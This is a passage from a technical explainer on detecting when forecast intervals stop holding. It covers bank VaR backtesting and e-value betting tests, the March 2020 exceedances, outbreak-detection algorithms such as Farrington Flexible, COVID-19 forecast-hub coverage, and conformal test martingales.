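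The bank with four misses in a row shows how this differs from an annual count. Suppose the bettor stakes 2% of current wealth each day. Each day without a miss multiplies wealth by 0.98, and each miss multiplies it by 0.98 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98. After 100 days without a miss, wealth has fallen to 0.13. The four misses raise it to 10.5, so the alarm comes on day 104. By the end of the year, wealth has fallen back to 0.55, and someone who checked it only then would see nothing unusual.

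Wang and colleagues let the stake depend on past data instead of fixing it at 2%. They suggest using wealth levels of 2, 5 and 10 as successive warnings, much like the Basel zones. In a later version, Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025) tested this in 1,000 simulations of 500 trading days. Some of the forecasts came from a model that wrongly assumed normally distributed shocks and so underestimated how often large losses occur. With these forecasts, the wealth reached 2 in 97% of simulations, after 158 days on average, and 10 in 75%, after 287 days on average. With forecasts from the true model, it reached 2 in 15% of simulations and 10 in 0.2%. A warning at 2 therefore comes about half a year earlier than one at 10, but causes many more false alarms.

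The method makes no assumptions about the distribution of losses, which makes it slower to detect changes. In simulations with a sudden rise in the persistence of volatility, Wang and colleagues found that their method raised alarms up to about 30 days later than Hoga and Demetrescu's test. That test assumes a particular model of volatility, the same one that generated the simulated data.

Other recent work gives supervisors a reason not to conclude too much from a passed test. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compared three ways to forecast a 99% loss limit for a future on the S&P 500 share index from 2008 to 2022. The least accurate was historical simulation, which takes the limit directly from the past 250 days of results and so reacts slowly to a crisis. Its average score was 5.11, compared with 4.02 and 4.09 for the two models that track volatility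 (lower is better). Yet it was the only one of the three that a standard regression test of calibration did not reject. A rule based only on calibration could therefore encourage banks to use a model that adjusts slowly when the market changes.

*Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* (Jiao, Wang and Zhao, 2025) extends e-value tests to comparisons between a bank's model and a regulator's standard model. Such a comparison could help explain misses. The cause is probably a flaw in the bank's model if it performs much worse than the standard one, but a change in the market is more likely if both suddenly fail together.

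These methods have not replaced the count in the Basel rules. The Committee now bases capital requirements on expected shortfall, but it still tests banks' models by counting how often losses exceed a VaR limit over 250 days.

### March 2020

When markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many banks had misses at the same time. Abboud and colleagues collected data from 25 US banks, nine of them systemically important, meaning that their failure could endanger the financial system. These nine had 57 misses in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. With accurate limits, they would have had between five and six in total.

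Chance cannot plausibly explain this. The misses at different banks were not independent, since the banks were exposed to the same markets. But a single bank with an accurate model and independent misses would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of six or more misses in a quarter.

The losses came from several markets rather than from a single badly modelled one. Credit trading contributed to 50 of the 57 misses, interest rates to 32, equities to 20 and other markets to 25, and many misses involved several of these markets. Losses on the days of the misses totalled $6.3 billion.

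To find out whether better models would have avoided the misses, Abboud and colleagues applied simple models to an equal mix of US shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Some of the models used historical simulation, and the others used GARCH, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and the square of today's surprise.

| Benchmark model | Misses in the first quarter of 2020 |
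|---|---|
| GARCH, parameters updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters updated every two weeks | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters frozen in 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data one week late | 9 |
| GARCH, parameters frozen in 2019 and data one week late | 11 |

The banks' average of 6.3 was close to the best benchmark results, although their portfolios were much more complicated. Abboud and colleagues concluded that unusual market conditions were the main cause of the misses. The comparison supports this but also shows that the choice of model mattered. Updating the GARCH parameters prevented three of nine misses, and a week's delay in the data added two misses when the parameters were frozen.

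The GARCH model also appeared to change. The coefficient for how much a surprise today raises tomorrow's variance was 0.29 in the data up to 6 March and 0.39 in the data up to 28 March. A model with the old coefficient would have raised its variance forecasts too little in response to the sudden turbulence. However, the standard errors were 0.07 and 0.11, so this change alone is weak evidence of a shift.

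The size of the market movements is more convincing evidence of a shift. The S&P 500 fell 12% on its worst day of the quarter, while its first-percentile daily fall in 2007 to 2009 was 6%. The VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose by 24.9 points in one day, compared with a 99th-percentile rise of 7.0 points during the earlier crisis. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the difference because they set the worst day of 2020 against a one-in-a-hundred day of the earlier period. Even so, there is little doubt that the market had changed since the period used to set the limits, which was calmer in most cases.

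The misses therefore correctly indicated a distribution shift, but they did not show that the banks had bad models. Misses caused by a sudden change in the market are false alarms for a supervisor who wants to identify bad models, but not for someone who wants to detect distribution shift.

### Should the misses have counted?

Under the US rule, the misses would have raised the banks' multipliers, which would have increased their capital requirements by $3.3 billion. Regulators first let banks cap their multipliers at end-of-2019 levels. They later left all misses from 6 to 27 March 2020 out of the count. They still counted misses outside this window because they found that most came from month-end changes in valuations or from risks specific to one bank.

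Regulators gave two reasons. The multiplier is meant to penalise poor models, and they believed the market had caused these misses. They also feared that higher requirements would make banks lend less and withdraw from trading while they were losing money, which would deepen the downturn. Capital requirements had already risen without the multiplier, because higher volatility increases VaR itself. The largest banks made money from trading overall, because profits on new positions more than offset the hypothetical losses on the old ones.

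The Basel Committee had foreseen such a case in its 1996 framework. It acknowledged that a major change in market behaviour could cause many misses for a single reason, so ten of them might not deserve the same response as ten separate failures. A supervisor could instead require the bank to adapt its model as quickly as possible. But the Committee wanted to allow this only "under the most extraordinary circumstances" and otherwise insisted on an automatic increase for red results.

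There is a reasonable case against excluding the misses. Abboud and colleagues note that the multiplier is partly intended to compensate for changes in the distribution of returns over time, and the distribution did change in March. Whatever the reason, the limits were too low. A blanket exclusion also treats a bank that updated its model every day the same as one that used old data, which weakens the incentive to adapt quickly. This is a real concern, because a 2020 working paper by Anderson and Mawhirter, which Abboud and colleagues cite, found that the models of individual trading desks were slow to reflect new information during the crash.

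The *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020), from Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), let banks offset the increase by reducing another capital charge. That relief ended in September 2020, and Britain moved to a more selective approach. According to the PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), banks then had to apply to exclude misses that did not result from deficiencies in their models. This is closer to the burden of proof the Committee set out in 1996.

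A supervisor can waive the capital penalty for a bank's misses and still keep them on record as evidence that the model needs updating. The Basel rules help by requiring banks to document and explain every miss. The 1996 framework listed possible explanations, including misreported positions, calculation errors, imprecise models, chance, unexpectedly high volatility, changed correlations between markets, and losses from trading during the day. Only the changes in volatility and correlations are clear cases of distribution shift, and a count of misses alone doesn't separate them from the other causes.

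### Limits that are too wide

A bank can avoid misses by reporting a higher VaR than it expects. This raises its capital requirement but makes a penalty less likely. Abboud and colleagues cite a 2017 study by O'Brien and Szerszeń that found banks' limits overly conservative before and after the 2008 financial crisis. They note that this caution may have reduced the number of misses in March 2020. The similarity between the banks' 6.3 misses and the best benchmark's six may therefore make the banks' models look better than they are.

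An overly cautious limit also hides changes in the market. Suppose trading results are normally distributed around zero, and their standard deviation rises by half while the limit stays the same.

| Limit | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Average misses in 250 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1% | 6.0% | 15 |
| 10% too high | 0.5% | 4.4% | 11 |
| 50% too high | 0.02% | 1.0% | 2.5 |

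If the bank's limit was accurate before the market changed, the bank would be deep in the red zone within a year. If the limit was 50% too high, the miss rate would rise about fortyfold, but only to the nominal 1%. The bank would probably stay in the green zone, and its model would look perfectly calibrated despite the change.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a smaller margin by raising the models' limits by 10% in their simulations. For the faulty model that assumed normally distributed shocks, the share of simulations in which the wealth reached 10 fell from 75% to 41%. For a slightly better model, which allowed for large shocks but not for their asymmetry, it fell from 40% to 12%.

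They found a similar effect in real data when they forecast the expected shortfall of the NASDAQ share index from 2005 to 2021, using a model that adjusted to volatility every day. The wealth reached 2 after 540 trading days and 10 after 2,889. When they raised the same forecasts by 10%, the wealth never reached 2, although the period included the 2008 crisis and the crash of March 2020.

The test raises no alarm here because it is designed to detect only underestimated risk and to favor caution. Jiao and colleagues also describe a two-sided version that can reject overestimated risk. But at a nominal coverage of 99%, evidence of excessive caution accumulates slowly. An accurate limit has more than a 5% chance of producing no misses for 298 trading days, so a year without a miss is weak evidence that the limit is too cautious. With an accurate 90% interval, 29 days without a miss would be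 about as unlikely. A bank that wants cautious limits for its capital can therefore calculate a second, narrower interval without a safety margin and use it only to monitor the model.

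## The record of public health: outbreaks and epidemic forecasts

Public health agencies also set limits in advance and check whether the next observation exceeds them. They call an observation above the limit an exceedance. Because a disease can spread while the agency waits for more evidence, an epidemiologist may suspect an outbreak after one exceedance, whereas a bank supervisor suspects the model after many misses. More recently, groups that published weekly forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza have also counted how often their prediction intervals contained the observed values.

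### How Farrington Flexible sets a limit

England's health agency, now called the UK Health Security Agency, has automatically checked laboratory reports for outbreaks since the early 1990s. Its current weekly algorithm, Farrington Flexible, sets a separate limit for each type of organism. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) and *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describe how it works.

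The algorithm first fits a regression to about five years of weekly counts:

log μ = θ + βt + δ,

where μ is the expected count in week t, β is the trend and δ is a seasonal effect with ten levels. One of these levels covers the seven weeks around the current date in each earlier year, so the forecast depends heavily on comparable weeks. The variance of a count is φμ, where φ is at least 1 and allows for more variation than a Poisson distribution has. The regression leaves out the latest 26 weeks so that an outbreak that has just begun doesn't raise its own limit.

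Past outbreaks would also raise the limit, so the algorithm gives less weight to past counts far above their fitted values. It measures the distance with the Anscombe residual, which behaves roughly like a number of standard deviations. If a week's residual exceeds 2.58, the algorithm divides that week's weight by the square of the residual and refits the regression.

The limit U is the 99.5th percentile of a negative binomial distribution with the fitted mean and variance. It is therefore the top of a one-sided 99.5% prediction interval. The exceedance score of a new count y is

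X = (y − μ)/(U − μ),

and the algorithm raises an alarm if X is 1 or more. It ignores organisms with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks.

Suppose that midway through the five-year record, a type of salmonella caused about 16 cases a week at this time of year, and that cases have since grown by 9% a year. The expected count is now about 20. If φ is 2, the variance is 40 and the limit is 39 cases. A count of 30 scores 10/19, or 0.53, and raises no alarm, while a count of 42 scores 22/19, or 1.16, and raises one. If a past outbreak week had 45 cases when the regression predicted 16, its residual is about 4.2, so that week gets about one-eighteenth of the usual weight.

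The algorithm judges each week separately, so two consecutive weeks with 38 cases would each score 0.95 and cause no alarm. If weeks are independent, the probability of two counts that high is about one in 15,000, compared with one in 170 for a single week that reaches the limit. Salmon and colleagues also describe charts that accumulate evidence over several weeks, which can detect such a small but sustained rise.

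### Tests with known outbreaks

The alarms are hard to evaluate on real data because nobody knows exactly when every outbreak began and ended. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, separated twenty years of English and Welsh counts into an ordinary baseline and outbreaks. They then moved the outbreaks forward by a year and added them back to the baseline, which produced test data with realistic outbreaks and known dates.

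The agency's original algorithm raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks, while two newer versions did so in 0.76% and 0.87%. The newer versions detected slightly fewer outbreaks, 51% and 53% compared with 57%. All three versions caught only about half of the outbreaks that lasted a single week, but more than 80% of those that lasted at least seven. The agency adopted one of the newer versions, accepting a small loss of sensitivity to halve the false alarms.

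The agency also monitors daily counts of symptoms, such as cough or diarrhoea, from doctors' consultations, emergency departments and a telephone helpline. In *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for Daily Syndromic Surveillance Aberration Detection*, Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019) compared Farrington Flexible with RAMMIE, the agency's own daily method, and four variants of EARS, a system used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They simulated 16 types of series 100 times each, with different volumes, trends, seasons and weekly patterns, then added outbreaks of four sizes that lasted about three weeks.

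Specificity in the table is the share of days without such an outbreak on which a method raised no alarm. The last column multiplies the resulting false-alarm rate by 12,000, roughly the number of series the agency analyses every day.

| Method | Basis of the limit | Specificity | False alarms per day in 12,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | Regression on seven-day totals | 98.1% | 230 |
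| EARS-NB | Regression on seven-day totals | 96.9% | 370 |
| RAMMIE | Regression on daily counts | 95.3% | 560 |
| EARS-C1 | Latest seven totals | 92.2% | 940 |
| EARS-C2 | Seven totals, skipping the latest two | 83.4% | 2,000 |
| EARS-C3 | Recent C2 results combined | 81.2% | 2,300 |

Farrington Flexible also had the highest sensitivity, meaning it raised alarms on the largest share of outbreak days. But RAMMIE was more likely to raise at least one alarm during an outbreak, and typically did so two to three days earlier. Noufaily and colleagues attribute this to the seven-day totals, which Farrington Flexible needed because it was designed for weekly data. On the first day of an outbreak, six of the seven days in the total came before it, which dilutes the signal. Later the totals stay high, which keeps the alarm on more consistently.

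Two details make RAMMIE's advantage less clear. The timeliness measure scored a missed outbreak as if detection had taken the outbreak's entire duration, so a method that missed more outbreaks also looked slower. EARS-C1 and EARS-C2 were at least as quick as RAMMIE, but with many more false alarms. One likely reason is that consecutive seven-day totals share six days, so they differ little from each other and a limit based on their standard deviation is too tight.

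### Thousands of limits at once

Even perfectly calibrated limits produce many false alarms by chance when an agency checks thousands of series. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, note that the weekly system covers more than 3,300 organisms. If each organism had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each week, the system would produce about 16 false alarms a week.

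Most organisms are too rare to cause an alarm. In the data Enki and colleagues used, only 959 of the 2,304 organisms with a long enough record ever had five cases within four weeks. At the error rates they measured, these 959 would cause about 16 false alarms a week with the original algorithm and seven or eight with the newer ones. Exact 99.5% limits would cause about five.

Epidemiologists use the exceedance score to decide which alarms to examine first. In the salmonella example, 60 cases would score 2.1 and rank above an organism that scored 1.16. The epidemiologists then consider the disease and recent weeks, and investigate only some of the alarms. This works because experts review the list. A forecasting system that automatically retrained a model after every exceedance would retrain several models each week for no reason.

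The daily figures in the table are less certain than the weekly ones because they assume that the simulated series represent all 12,000 equally well. Some of the "false" alarms also came from seasonal epidemics that Noufaily and colleagues had added but did not count as outbreaks. RAMMIE's specificity was especially low in a series that resembled influenza-like illness, where many of its alarms may have been reasonable.

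### Old outbreaks in the baseline

An old outbreak that remains in the baseline can hide a new one. Suppose the salmonella data include an unrecorded outbreak that the algorithm does not fully discount. If this raises the estimate of φ from 2 to 3, the limit rises from 39 to 45 cases even if the expected count stays at 20. The week with 42 cases then scores 0.88, which is too low to trigger an alarm.

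Salmon and colleagues show this effect in German data from 2011. They applied EARS-C1 to weekly cases of *Salmonella* Newport, and it detected an outbreak from contaminated sprouts. The outbreak weeks then entered the seven-week baseline and raised the limit so much that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak soon afterwards.

Gopaluni, Link and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Rolling Surveillance Methods in Context of Prior Aberrations*, tested how past disturbances in the baseline data affect outbreak detection. They based their simulations on five years of data on respiratory infections in Liberia and added disturbances of different sizes and dates to the baseline. The disturbances generally made five common algorithms less sensitive to new outbreaks. EARS did well when the baseline contained no recent disturbance. The Farrington algorithm remained sensitive even after a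 recent one, but raised more false alarms.

Discounting high counts may explain the Farrington result. The original algorithm reduced the weight of any week with a residual above 1. If residuals are roughly normal, about 16% of ordinary weeks exceed that value, so the algorithm discounted much of the ordinary variation and set its limits too low. In their 2012 evaluation, Noufaily and colleagues identified this as a main cause of false alarms. With the newer cutoff of 2.58, the algorithm discounts only about 0.5% of ordinary weeks.

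### The daily COVID-19 version

In 2020, no COVID-19 data existed from earlier years, and the epidemic changed too quickly for weekly alarms. The English agency therefore adapted Farrington Flexible to produce daily limits for 316 local authorities from 1 July 2020. According to Simms and colleagues, the new version fitted an exponential trend and day-of-the-week effects to a six-week baseline, then forecast the most recent 14 days, which were not part of the baseline.

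The agency gave each authority a colour based on these 14 days. An authority was red if cases exceeded the upper 99% limit on at least two days, or the expected value on at least 12. It was amber if cases exceeded the limit on one day, or the expected value on 10 or 11. Otherwise it was green.

This rule is in effect a miss-rate monitor with two intervals, since exceeding the expected value is roughly a miss of a one-sided 50% interval. If days were independent and the forecasts were right, each authority would have about a 1.5% chance of being red, so four or five of the 316 would be red on a typical day. The true number was probably higher, because a wrong trend shifts all 14 forecasts in the same direction.

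The model's baseline was an extrapolated exponential trend, so cases that had grown at a constant rate for two months would match the forecast and cause no alarm. An alarm therefore indicated that growth had accelerated, and an authority could be rated green while its epidemic was growing fast. The agency also gave local teams the estimated growth rate, which showed them when this was happening.

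Simms and colleagues assessed the forecasts over 300 days in 2021 and 2022. The root-mean-square error averaged 40 cases a day for forecasts one day ahead and 103 for forecasts 14 days ahead, when cases averaged 216 a day. Errors grew when infections rose, as they must for an alarm system to work. But the researchers could not calculate sensitivity or specificity, because nobody knew when the true local surges had occurred.

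A change in testing caused many false alarms in March 2021. The model originally adjusted for the number of tests, so it effectively monitored the share that were positive. From 8 March, secondary schools began regular rapid testing, which added many negative results and lowered that share. About a week later, the number of tests dropped, the share rose again, and more authorities turned red. The agency removed the adjustment and monitored case numbers alone, which changed one authority in the paper from red to green.

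The data had changed, but the epidemic had not caused the alarms. More testing can also raise case counts and set off alarms when infections have not increased. Salmon and colleagues note that reported campylobacter infections in Germany rose during a large *E. coli* outbreak in 2011, probably because doctors were testing more patients for gut infections. An agency therefore needs to track changes in testing separately.

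Local officials generally liked the agency's COVID-19 reports, and in late summer 2020 authorities rated red received priority for extra testing and contact tracing. Users had concerns about how to interpret the graphs after the adjustment for testing disappeared. Acceptance is weak evidence that the ratings were accurate, though Simms and colleagues treat it as a sign of validity. They call the system a proof of concept and recommend testing it on known outbreaks.

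### How often epidemic forecasts held

Starting in April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined forecasts from many teams into a weekly ensemble. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who helped run the hub, compared the ensemble's state-level 95% intervals with the outcomes. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* did the same for an ensemble forecast of US influenza hospital admissions.

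| Ensemble forecast | Coverage of 95% intervals, one week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, to September 2021 | 89–92% | 88% |
| COVID-19 cases, to September 2021 | 89–92% | Below 80% |
| Influenza admissions, 2021–22 | 89.6% | 83.7% |
| Influenza admissions, 2022–23 | 85.7% | 77.9% |

Some periods were much worse than these averages. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, so the miss rate was more than ten times the nominal 5%. Reich and colleagues report that in calmer periods, even forecasts three or four weeks ahead could look accurate for many months.

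The 50% intervals were also too narrow. Lopez and colleagues found that no team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes, averaged over the whole period. Surges alone probably do not explain this. If the intervals had contained 50% of outcomes the rest of the time, they would have had to miss every outcome in 28% of all weeks to average 36%. Some of the misses probably reflect overconfident forecasts rather than a change in the epidemic.

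Forecasts in other countries had similar problems. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* found that prediction intervals generally contained the observed values less often than stated during the onset of the second wave in late 2020. In Australia, the ensemble tended to predict too few cases at the start of a wave and too many at its peak, but *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* shows examples of observed peaks that still fell within the intervals. Some of these intervals were extremely wide, so they could contain the peak even if the forecasts had not predicted the turn.

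### What the organisers did

In September 2021, the hub's organisers stopped publishing ensemble forecasts of cases more than one week ahead and of hospital admissions more than 14 days ahead. After looking at the results, they chose an informal rule that coverage of the 95% intervals should never stay below 50% for more than three consecutive weeks. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule.

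Such a lenient rule makes sense because a national wave affects many states together, so a single bad week is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. If the states were independent, accurate 95% intervals would almost never miss in half of them at once. Reich and colleagues gave more weight to failures that lasted several weeks and recurred in different waves. They also checked whether the ensemble was more accurate than a simple forecast of no change, since very wide intervals would score well on coverage alone.

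The organisers kept producing the longer forecasts for research, but wanted to see them perform well during both the rise and the fall of another wave before publishing them again. The forecasts failed again in the next wave. In the last set of case forecasts that the CDC posted, in December 2021, most locations had case numbers outside the 95% interval at every horizon. Lopez and colleagues say the CDC stopped posting case forecasts that month, while CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* gives February 2022 as the end date.

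### Warning or confirmation?

A forecast can warn of a wave before it begins, but a miss can be identified only once the outcome is known. At best, misses can show early in a wave that cases are rising faster than forecast. The hub's record suggests that they can do this. Coverage of even the one-week forecasts fell below 50% in November 2020, as the winter wave began, and the CDC's real-time evaluation detected the problem. The misses only confirmed the wave, though, because case numbers were already rising by then.

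Requiring several weeks of low coverage delays the signal further. Under the hub's rule, a forecast fails only in the fourth consecutive week of low coverage. This rule is reasonable for deciding whether to publish a forecast, but much too slow for detecting a new wave.

Reporting delays add to the problem. In England, about 90% of COVID-19 cases were in the data by the fourth day after the test. Simms and colleagues report that cases there doubled every 1.5 to 3 days in late 2021. At that rate, cases would grow 2.5-fold to sixfold in four days. The agency left the latest days off its graphs and marked other recent days as uncertain.

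Laboratory reports of other diseases take longer. Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues found in *Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks From Laboratory Data With Reporting Delays* that the median delay was typically two to three weeks. The weekly English system avoided incomplete counts by using report dates instead of specimen dates. But laboratories sometimes send many results together, which can look like a sudden outbreak.

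Counting by specimen date avoids these artificial spikes but leaves recent counts too low. In one example from the paper, 15% of results arrive in the same week as the specimen, 65% by one week later, 85% by two weeks and 95% by three. The salmonella week with 42 cases would at first appear to have 6, then 27, 36 and 40. If the agency compared these incomplete counts with the limit of 39, the alarm would come three weeks late.

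Noufaily and colleagues instead reduce the expected count to match the share of results that should have arrived, and combine several recent weeks. In their example, an outbreak doubles the usual 10 cases a week. With only the current week's results, the chance of detecting it in its first week is 22%. With the previous two weeks included, the chance of detecting it by its third week is 96%, and detection comes on average 1.4 weeks after the first week.

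Another approach is to estimate the missing cases before looking for an outbreak. Gopaluni (2025), in *Statistical Methods for Improving Real-Time Outbreak Detection*, combined such estimates with a test for rising cases. In simulations with reporting delays, this method detected outbreaks faster and more reliably than the Farrington algorithm, especially for small and medium-sized waves.

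## Theory: turning a stream of misses into an alarm

The organisers of the COVID-19 hub chose their three-week rule after looking at the results, so nobody knows how often it would suspend a sound forecast. Statistical theory can be used to build monitors that limit false alarms to a rate chosen in advance, and to work out how quickly those monitors can react. The theory starts with two sources of false alarms that a simple count of misses doesn't account for: repeated testing and an uncertain baseline.

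### Repeated tests

Suppose an operator tests each day's forecasts for an unusual number of misses, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days.

Each day, the operator could instead test all forecasts made since deployment. Consecutive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly. But *When Your Model Stops Working* warns that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if it is repeated forever. The banks' 250-day count has this problem too, since its 10.8% chance of a false alarm applies to one test of one year's data.

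Dividing the 5% among the planned tests solves the problem only if the operator knows how many there will be, and it slows detection. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this correction is too cautious because it ignores the dependence between the tests.

### An uncertain baseline

As the first section explained, an interval's true miss rate varies around 10%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points if the interval is built from 99 past errors and about one point if it is built from 999. To derive the exact distribution for 99 errors, we can replace each error with its percentile in the true distribution of errors. These percentiles are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the interval's true coverage is the 90th smallest of them. The coverage therefore has a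 Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90%.

For n independent calibration errors and a nominal coverage of 1 − α, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true coverage follows a Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)) distribution across calibration sets, with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail of this distribution to calculate how often a calibration set gives coverage that is too low. With 99 errors and a nominal coverage of 90%, the true miss rate is above 15% for about 6% of calibration sets.

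This affects any test that treats 10% as the known miss rate. In 250 independent forecasts, an interval that misses exactly 10% of the time has 25 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A test that raises an alarm at 15 or fewer misses, or at 35 or more, raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. But as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows, the count also depends on which errors happened to be in the calibration set, so its distribution is wider than a binomial one. With 99 calibration errors, the standard deviation is 8.8 misses, and the same test raises a false alarm more than a quarter of the time.

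### A bet on misses

The betting monitors from the section on banks solve the problem of repeated testing. For a 90% interval, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes 20% of their current wealth on each forecast. A miss returns ten times the stake, which multiplies wealth by 0.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. A hit (an outcome inside the interval) returns nothing, which multiplies wealth by 0.8. The monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20.

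Timans and colleagues write the factor as 1 + λ(z − ε), where z is one for a miss and zero for a hit, ε is the highest acceptable miss rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. Here ε is 0.1 and λ is 2. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) derives the same kind of bet by comparing two explanations of the data. If the explanations are miss rates of 10% and 28%, a miss is 0.28/0.10 = 2.8 times as likely under the second as under the first, and a hit is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8 times as likely.

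If the chance of a miss is p, one forecast multiplies wealth on average by

2.8p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 2p.

This is 1 when p is 10% and less than 1 when p is lower. So expected wealth cannot grow as long as the chance of a miss, given everything that happened before, is at most 10%.

This limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. Stopping cannot raise expected wealth, so expected wealth is still at most 1 after any number of forecasts. The bettor holds at least 20 whenever there is an alarm, so 20 times the probability of an alarm is at most 1, and the probability is at most 5%. This holds for any number of forecasts, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every forecast. This result is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

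The 5% limit is somewhat cautious because the miss that triggers the alarm usually raises wealth above 20, to as much as 56. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of exactly 10%, the true probability of ever raising a false alarm is between 1.8% and 5%.

### How fast the bet detects a change

A miss adds 1.030 to the logarithm of wealth, and a hit subtracts 0.223. If the miss rate rises to 30%, the average gain per forecast is 0.3 × 1.030 − 0.7 × 0.223, or about 0.153. An alarm requires a total gain of ln 20, about 3.0, so it takes about 20 forecasts. The exact average number of forecasts is between 20 and 26, again because wealth usually jumps past the threshold.

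By the same calculation, the average gain is negative when the miss rate is below 17.8%, so wealth tends to shrink even if the interval misses too often. An operator who wants to detect a rate of 15% needs a smaller bet, for example one with factors of 1.5 and 0.944. This bet detects a rate of 15% in about 245 forecasts, but takes 37 instead of 20 to detect a rate of 30%. Timans and colleagues let the bettor adjust λ after each outcome, which keeps the 5% limit as long as each bet depends only on past data.

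Ville's inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee detection. Valentin tested a monitor of this kind on simulated robots that estimated their own position, using 90% intervals and an alarm threshold of 20. The robots drifted in a way their model did not include. None of the 20 runs with the smallest drift raised an alarm within 500 steps. When the drift was four times as large, nine of 20 runs did, typically after about 143 steps.

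### Misses that come in clusters

The 5% limit holds only if the chance of a miss is at most 10% whatever happened before. Valentin notes that this is stricter than an average miss rate of 10%. Three misses in a row multiply wealth by 22, enough for an alarm if they come at the start. If misses are independent, one monitor in 1,000 starts this way. But if one wrong temperature forecast causes misses all afternoon, runs of three hourly misses will be common.

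Day-ahead forecasts make this worse. The New York operator publishes all 24 of the next day's hourly forecasts at once, so a miss at 5 p.m. cannot affect the 6 p.m. forecast. The monitor could bet only on forecasts that the operator made after learning the result of the previous bet, such as the 6 p.m. forecast on every second day. The 20 forecasts needed to detect a 30% miss rate would then take 40 days. This spacing doesn't help if the errors persist for longer, as they do in New York.

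The condition can fail badly in practice. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), detectors designed to limit how often they raise false alarms raised an alarm in all 135 replays of recorded forecast streams, at every threshold tested. An operator should therefore run a monitor on data from a stable period before trusting its stated error rate.

### From misses to p-values

Ville's inequality doesn't remove the uncertainty about the baseline. Suppose an unlucky calibration set gives a frozen interval a true miss rate of 13%. If misses are independent, the lifetime chance of an alarm at a threshold of 20 is then between 10% and 18%, even though nothing has changed since calibration.

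Conformal p-values avoid this problem by ranking each new error among all earlier errors, including those in the calibration set, and then adding it to the set for later rankings. If four of 99 earlier errors are larger than the new one, it is the fifth largest of 100, and its p-value is a random number between 0.04 and 0.05. The randomness spreads the p-values evenly and breaks ties. As before, a p-value of 0.1 or less corresponds to a miss of a 90% interval, but this interval is now recalculated after every forecast.

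If the errors are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They are uniform by the ranking argument in the first section. They are independent because every order of the errors is equally likely, so knowing the order of the first 99 doesn't help predict where the 100th will rank. The size of the calibration set no longer matters for false alarms, because the argument doesn't depend on the true distribution of errors.

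The bettor can now bet on the whole p-value. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes the general form. Before each forecast, the bettor chooses a betting function f that is never negative and has an area of one between 0 and 1. When the p-value arrives, wealth is multiplied by f(p). For uniform p-values the average factor equals that area, so the bet is fair. The resulting wealth,

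Sₙ = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × fₙ(pₙ),

is a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Ville's inequality applies as before, so an alarm at 20 has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%.

The earlier bet on misses is the special case in which f is 2.8 for p-values up to 0.1 and 0.8 for the rest. The Simple Jumper splits the wealth among five bettors whose f is 1 + ε(p − ½), with ε equal to −1, −½, 0, ½ or 1. The bettor with ε = −1 gains when errors become larger, and the one with ε = 1 gains when they become smaller. Before each forecast, the method pools a fixed share of every bettor's wealth and divides it equally, so that none becomes too poor to respond to a later change. Hallberg Szabadváry replaces these linear functions with curves, which can also detect p-values that pile up at both ends or in the middle while their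 average stays at ½.

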